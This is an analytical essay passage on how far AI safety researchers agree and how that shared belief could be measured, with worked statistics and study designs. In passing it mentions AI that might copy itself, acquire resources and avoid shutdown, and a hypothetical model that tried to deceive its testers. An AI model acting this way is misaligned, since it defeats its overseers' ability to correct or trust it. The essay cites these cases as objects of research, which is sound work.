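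Advisers who agree that a measure would reduce the risk of catastrophe can still disagree about how much, and so about whether to adopt it. Suppose a rule requiring outside testing would cost 0.1% as much as the catastrophe. An adviser who puts the risk at 95% but thinks testing removes only a thousandth of it should reject the rule. An adviser who puts the risk at 5% and thinks testing removes a tenth of it should consider the rule worth five times its cost.

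The same variable can overturn Jones's large figures. He approximates the share of GDP worth spending each year as:

$$\text{share of GDP} \approx W - \frac{1}{\xi T}$$

Here $W$ is the value of the lives threatened by the removable part of the risk, measured in years of GDP. $T$ is the number of years of spending, and $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, $W$ is 0.6 and the second term is 0.2. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, $W$ would fall to 0.12 and it would be best to spend nothing, even though the risk of extinction would still be 1%.

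So a measure can keep support despite disagreement about threat models only if it is inexpensive and helps, or at least does no harm, under each of them. Securing model weights probably qualifies because it serves all three policy programmes, but releasing models openly does not, since some researchers favour it and others fear it.

The historical cases support the same conclusion, because the experts in each knew what kind of change to push for. Cutting CFCs would protect the ozone layer, cutting carbon dioxide emissions would limit warming, and arms controllers wanted to make a surprise attack less tempting.

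### Experts quoted against experts

A divided field also gives politicians a choice of experts. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI systems to test them and limit the risks they found. A press release from California Senate District 11 named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters and called them the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI scientist, to propose guardrails for future legislation. Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported, and her AI company had raised $230 million.

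It is unclear how much the disagreement among experts mattered. Newsom said the bill was too broad and applied strict standards to even basic functions of large systems, and he might have vetoed it whatever the experts thought. But their disagreement made the veto easier to defend, because he could reject the advice of two famous scientists and still say he was listening to science. Li wrote that the bill would harm American innovation, and more agreement that catastrophe is plausible would not have answered that objection.

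Cross would expect this. She predicted that the more cohesive group has more influence, and proposed that experts face higher barriers when rival communities offer conflicting evidence or when changing a policy would be expensive. If she is right, a divided field should get cheap measures adopted more often than costly ones, even where the costly ones are worth the money. Opponents of regulation also have an easier task, since to cooperate they only need to agree on leaving the law as it is.

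### State competition as the rival explanation

Kalish attributes AI safety researchers' lack of lasting influence to competition between the great powers, not to disagreement among experts. If he is right, the researchers would gain little influence even if they agreed on more.

Some evidence supports him. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey in which a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Respondents included former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. People with this background already take the danger seriously, so a failure to persuade them that catastrophe is plausible can't be the only reason the race continues. However, the survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which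 campaigns on the issue, and its respondents may have been unusually interested in AI risk. They could also accept the danger but see no remedy that experts agree on, in which case division among experts would still partly explain why the race continues.

Thin consensus seems to have had some effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that AI safety gained legitimacy as a potential policy priority after leading Chinese figures took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but remained a lower priority than faster economic growth. This is roughly what both explanations predict, because agreement that the problem exists put it on the agenda but did not settle how much to sacrifice for it.

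To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could sort proposed measures by whether experts agree they would help and whether they could make a country lose its lead.

| | Could cost the country its lead | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree it would help** | If division is the obstacle, governments should often adopt it; if rivalry is, they should refuse | Both explanations predict adoption |
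| **Experts disagree** | Both predict little expert influence | If division is the obstacle, politics should decide; if rivalry is, experts who favour it should often succeed |

Only the top-left and bottom-right cells are informative. A long compulsory delay for outside testing might belong in the top-left cell, if experts came to agree on one, and public money for a disputed line of alignment research might belong in the bottom-right. The researcher would have to classify the measures before knowing which ones governments adopted. Timing could also help. If rivalry eased while experts remained divided, their influence should grow under Kalish's account but change little under the division account.

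Comparing countries is less reliable than it seems. Governments without a leading AI company hear from the same divided experts and have no lead to lose, so strict rules there might appear to support Kalish. But those countries would also give up less by adopting such rules, and measures that require little sacrifice are the ones that should pass even when experts disagree.

Any such test would also have to allow for ordinary politics. In June 2026, Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that party politics would probably stop the Great American AI Act, even if it was a deal worth making. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical as well. Neither reason has much to do with China or disagreements about alignment.

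## How shared belief could be measured

Most surveys of AI safety researchers ask how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Haas's criteria concern what members value, what they think causes the problem, what evidence they accept and what they do about it. The 2020 survey of catastrophe scenarios and Field's survey of AI experts asked about mechanisms, but neither covered standards of evidence or working practices.

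Probabilities are also an imperfect measure of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts about AI came from differences between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance, which a single probability describes badly. Its example is a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. One person, asked how confident they are that a star will come up, might answer 1/6, while another, asked whether one could, might answer 4/6. Two researchers could likewise give very different risk estimates because one reports the probability she can support and the other the probability he can't rule out.

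### Cultural consensus analysis

Anthropologists often ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers, and the answers they get often conflict. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to use the pattern of agreement among answers to tell whether people share one set of beliefs and what those beliefs are. Tennis players, for example, should agree with one another about tennis more than non-players do, because the players know the same answers and the non-players are guessing.

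Suppose that person $i$ knows a share $D_i$ of the answers to some true-or-false questions and guesses the rest. The chance that $i$ and $j$ give the same answer to a question is:

$$P(\text{match}) = D_i D_j + \frac{1 - D_i D_j}{2}$$

Two people who each know 80% of the answers will match on 82% of the questions, and two who know nothing will match on half. With three or more people, a researcher can use the matches to estimate how much each person knows. Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 general-knowledge questions. Their estimates, made without the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on the students' real scores.

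The method assumes that everyone draws on the same set of answers. To check this, the researcher puts the agreement between every pair of people into a matrix and calculates its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern of agreement each underlying dimension accounts for. If people share one set of beliefs, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. The standard in the 1986 paper was that it be several times as large as the second, and the usual rule today is at least three times.

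Take four safety researchers who answer questions about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Two think alignment is very hard and two think it is manageable. If their answers correlate at 0.6 within each pair and 0.1 across the pairs, the matrix is:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this group with one in which all four researchers agree equally.

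| | Everyone correlates at 0.6 | 0.6 within pairs, 0.1 across |
|---|---|---|
| First eigenvalue | 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.8 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.8 |
| Second eigenvalue | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4 |
| Ratio | 7 | About 1.3 |
| Interpretation | One shared set of beliefs | Two groups |

(This is a simplification. The original method corrects the matches for guessing and does not set the diagonal to 1.)

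A low ratio can mean either that there are two groups or that there are no coherent shared beliefs. When 24 people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first dimension accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%, so they clearly shared beliefs about contagion. When 23 people were asked which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues suspected two rival cultures and separately analysed the 12 people who seemed to belong together, but the figures were still 24% and 22%, so these people had no coherent shared beliefs about remedies. AI safety researchers who failed the test might therefore belong to several communities or to none, and an analyst would have to repeat the test within each cluster to find out which.

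Passing the test does not show that the shared beliefs are true. On one question, most of the students wrongly answered that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton. But Haas's definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true.

A more serious problem is that a divided field can pass. For two large camps of equal size, the ratio is roughly:

$$\frac{w + a}{w - a}$$

Here $w$ is the correlation within each camp and $a$ is the correlation across them. The ratio reaches three once $a$ is half of $w$. Camps with correlations of 0.6 within and 0.35 across would score about 3.8 despite a real division between them. A questionnaire full of claims that nearly every safety researcher accepts, such as that AI could escape human control, could hide the dispute over alignment in this way. *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers an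 alternative to the ratio of eigenvalues, but a better statistic can't make up for questions that avoid the dispute.

Romney and colleagues designed their model for shared knowledge and thought preferences needed a different one. Their model therefore suits causal beliefs and standards of evidence better than values.

### Adversarial collaboration

Consensus analysis can show that researchers disagree, but not what would change their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer to agreement.

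The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts in the field.

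| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Extinction or another very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

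The two groups hardly converged, and some of the changes in their estimates had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They estimated how likely each answer was, and how likely catastrophe would be if that answer were true. For example, someone who put the probability of catastrophe at 25% might see a 20% chance of a finding that would lower her estimate to 6.2%. Without that finding, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and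 avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

No short-term question explained much of the gap between the concerned and sceptical participants. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute more of it to long-term expectations: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are mostly causal beliefs. The groups also had different standards of evidence. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour.

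The most useful result for Haas's criteria came from asking participants whether economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070 would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Among the concerned, six thought it would lower the risk and five thought it would raise it. Some participants argued that such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others argued that it would be a sign of dangerous AI to come. People on the same side of the debate about the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether a given development increases the danger.

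The study compared mainly worried experts with sceptical generalists, so it provides little evidence about disagreement among safety researchers. A similar study might pair researchers who expect current alignment methods to fail with others who expect them to work. It would also be a small test of Haas's assumption that debate within a community leads to a new consensus. But eight weeks without convergence would not refute him, because scholars in other fields often finish adversarial collaborations without clearly changing their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

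The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* follows up on the 2022 tournament that led to the collaboration. It reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Their short-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term risk.

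### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, they see a summary of the group's answers, often with anonymous reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous one. If the answers still fall into two clusters after several rounds, the experts probably have a real disagreement, not just different information.

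MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, used this method. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no new precautions. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They agreed more about the industries they rated most and least vulnerable, such as national security and hotels, than about those in between.

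This panel included corporate risk managers and government policymakers as well as staff of AI safety institutes, so its agreement is not evidence about safety researchers in particular. Delphi surveys can also create the agreement they are meant to measure. Someone who learns her estimate is far from the median may move towards it only because she doubts herself, and people with unusual views may drop out. To detect this, researchers could ask a random subset of the panel to answer again without feedback, and require everyone who changed an answer to explain why.

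### Discourse network analysis

In discourse network analysis, researchers go through existing public statements in speeches, articles and interviews, and record who supported or rejected each claim. They then link people who took the same side on a claim. The resulting network shows who argues for similar positions, unlike a co-authorship network, which shows who works together.

Suppose three researchers all say AI could cause a catastrophe, but two say current alignment methods will fail and the third says they will work. Counting only shared claims links all three, but subtracting disagreements leaves only the two who expect failure linked, because the third agrees with each of them on one claim and disagrees on the other. The choice of claims can therefore make the field look more or less united, as in consensus analysis. Repeating the count for each year would show whether camps were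 forming or merging, without relying on researchers' memories of their past views.

*Why They Disagree* uses an automated method to analyse arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It finds that the two sides differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and less in their morals, and it interprets the adversarial collaboration the same way. This kind of analysis needs no access to the people involved and can cover far more of them.

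Public claims don't reliably show what people believe. Some people signed the pause letter without believing much of it, and company staff may avoid subjects that their employers consider sensitive. A researcher who never mentions AI-enabled human takeover may reject the idea or may work on something else.

### A study that would test all four criteria

These methods would work better together. A research team could collect claims about AI risk from public discourse, then ask researchers with opposing views to choose the ones they expect their peers to disagree on. Field did part of this by drawing his survey statements from 42 interviews with AI experts. But he chose common objections to AI safety, which are better at distinguishing safety researchers from sceptics than at revealing disagreements among safety researchers.

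The team would then need a sampling frame, a list of everyone who could be selected. It could combine staff lists from safety organisations, people who have published safety papers at major conferences and people who regularly post research on the alignment forums. The team should sample randomly from each source and record respondents' employers and training. Posting an open link on a forum would be much easier, but it would over-represent people who read that forum and like taking surveys.

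The questions could cover Haas's four criteria as follows.

| Criterion | What to ask | What would count against the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Principled beliefs | How much progress or freedom respondents would give up to lower the risk of catastrophe, and whose survival matters | Priorities vary as much as they do among other AI researchers |
| Causal beliefs | Which steps lead to catastrophe, and whether particular measures would raise or lower the risk | Answers do not fit one shared set of beliefs |
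| Notions of validity | How reliable a described study is, and how much its result should change a colleague's mind | Respondents judge the same method by whether they like its result |
| Policy enterprise | Which practices respondents used in the past year, and whether they think these reduce harm | Groups use different practices or consider one another's harmful |

A survey could test whether researchers share standards of evidence by describing the same experiment to all of them but randomly varying the result. Half would read that a model had tried to deceive its testers, and half would read that it had not. If pessimists rated the method as sound only in the first case and optimists only in the second, they would not be applying a common standard. The survey should ask separately what the result implies, because people who accept the same method can reasonably disagree about that.

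Surveys can still use probabilities to measure beliefs about mechanisms if the probabilities are conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. The gap shows how strongly the experts link speed to danger. Safety researchers could similarly estimate the risk with and without a treaty, stricter company safeguards or a longer American lead.

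The comparison group should include AI researchers who do not work on safety and, ideally, AI ethics researchers and campaigners. If other AI researchers gave the same answers about causes as safety researchers, those beliefs would be common to the whole discipline. If campaigners shared the safety researchers' values but not their causal beliefs or standards of evidence, that would support Haas's distinction between an epistemic community and a social movement.

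Finally, the team would have to repeat the survey, because Haas expected debates to end in consensus and members to withdraw if their causal beliefs failed. In the first survey, respondents could state what finding would make them stop advising governments. The team could then check whether they stopped if such a finding appeared. It would need to keep contacting people who left the field. It should also analyse newcomers separately, since their arrival could raise agreement even if nobody had changed their mind.

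The panel that Murphy and colleagues describe is a partial model for measuring shared belief, because it is due to survey AI experts, superforecasters and the public for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening survey in summer 2025. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report after a reader found an error involving a question that asked people to predict others' judgements. A study of shared belief would need careful wording to separate researchers' own views from their predictions of colleagues' views, because safety researchers have misjudged how much their colleagues agree with them.
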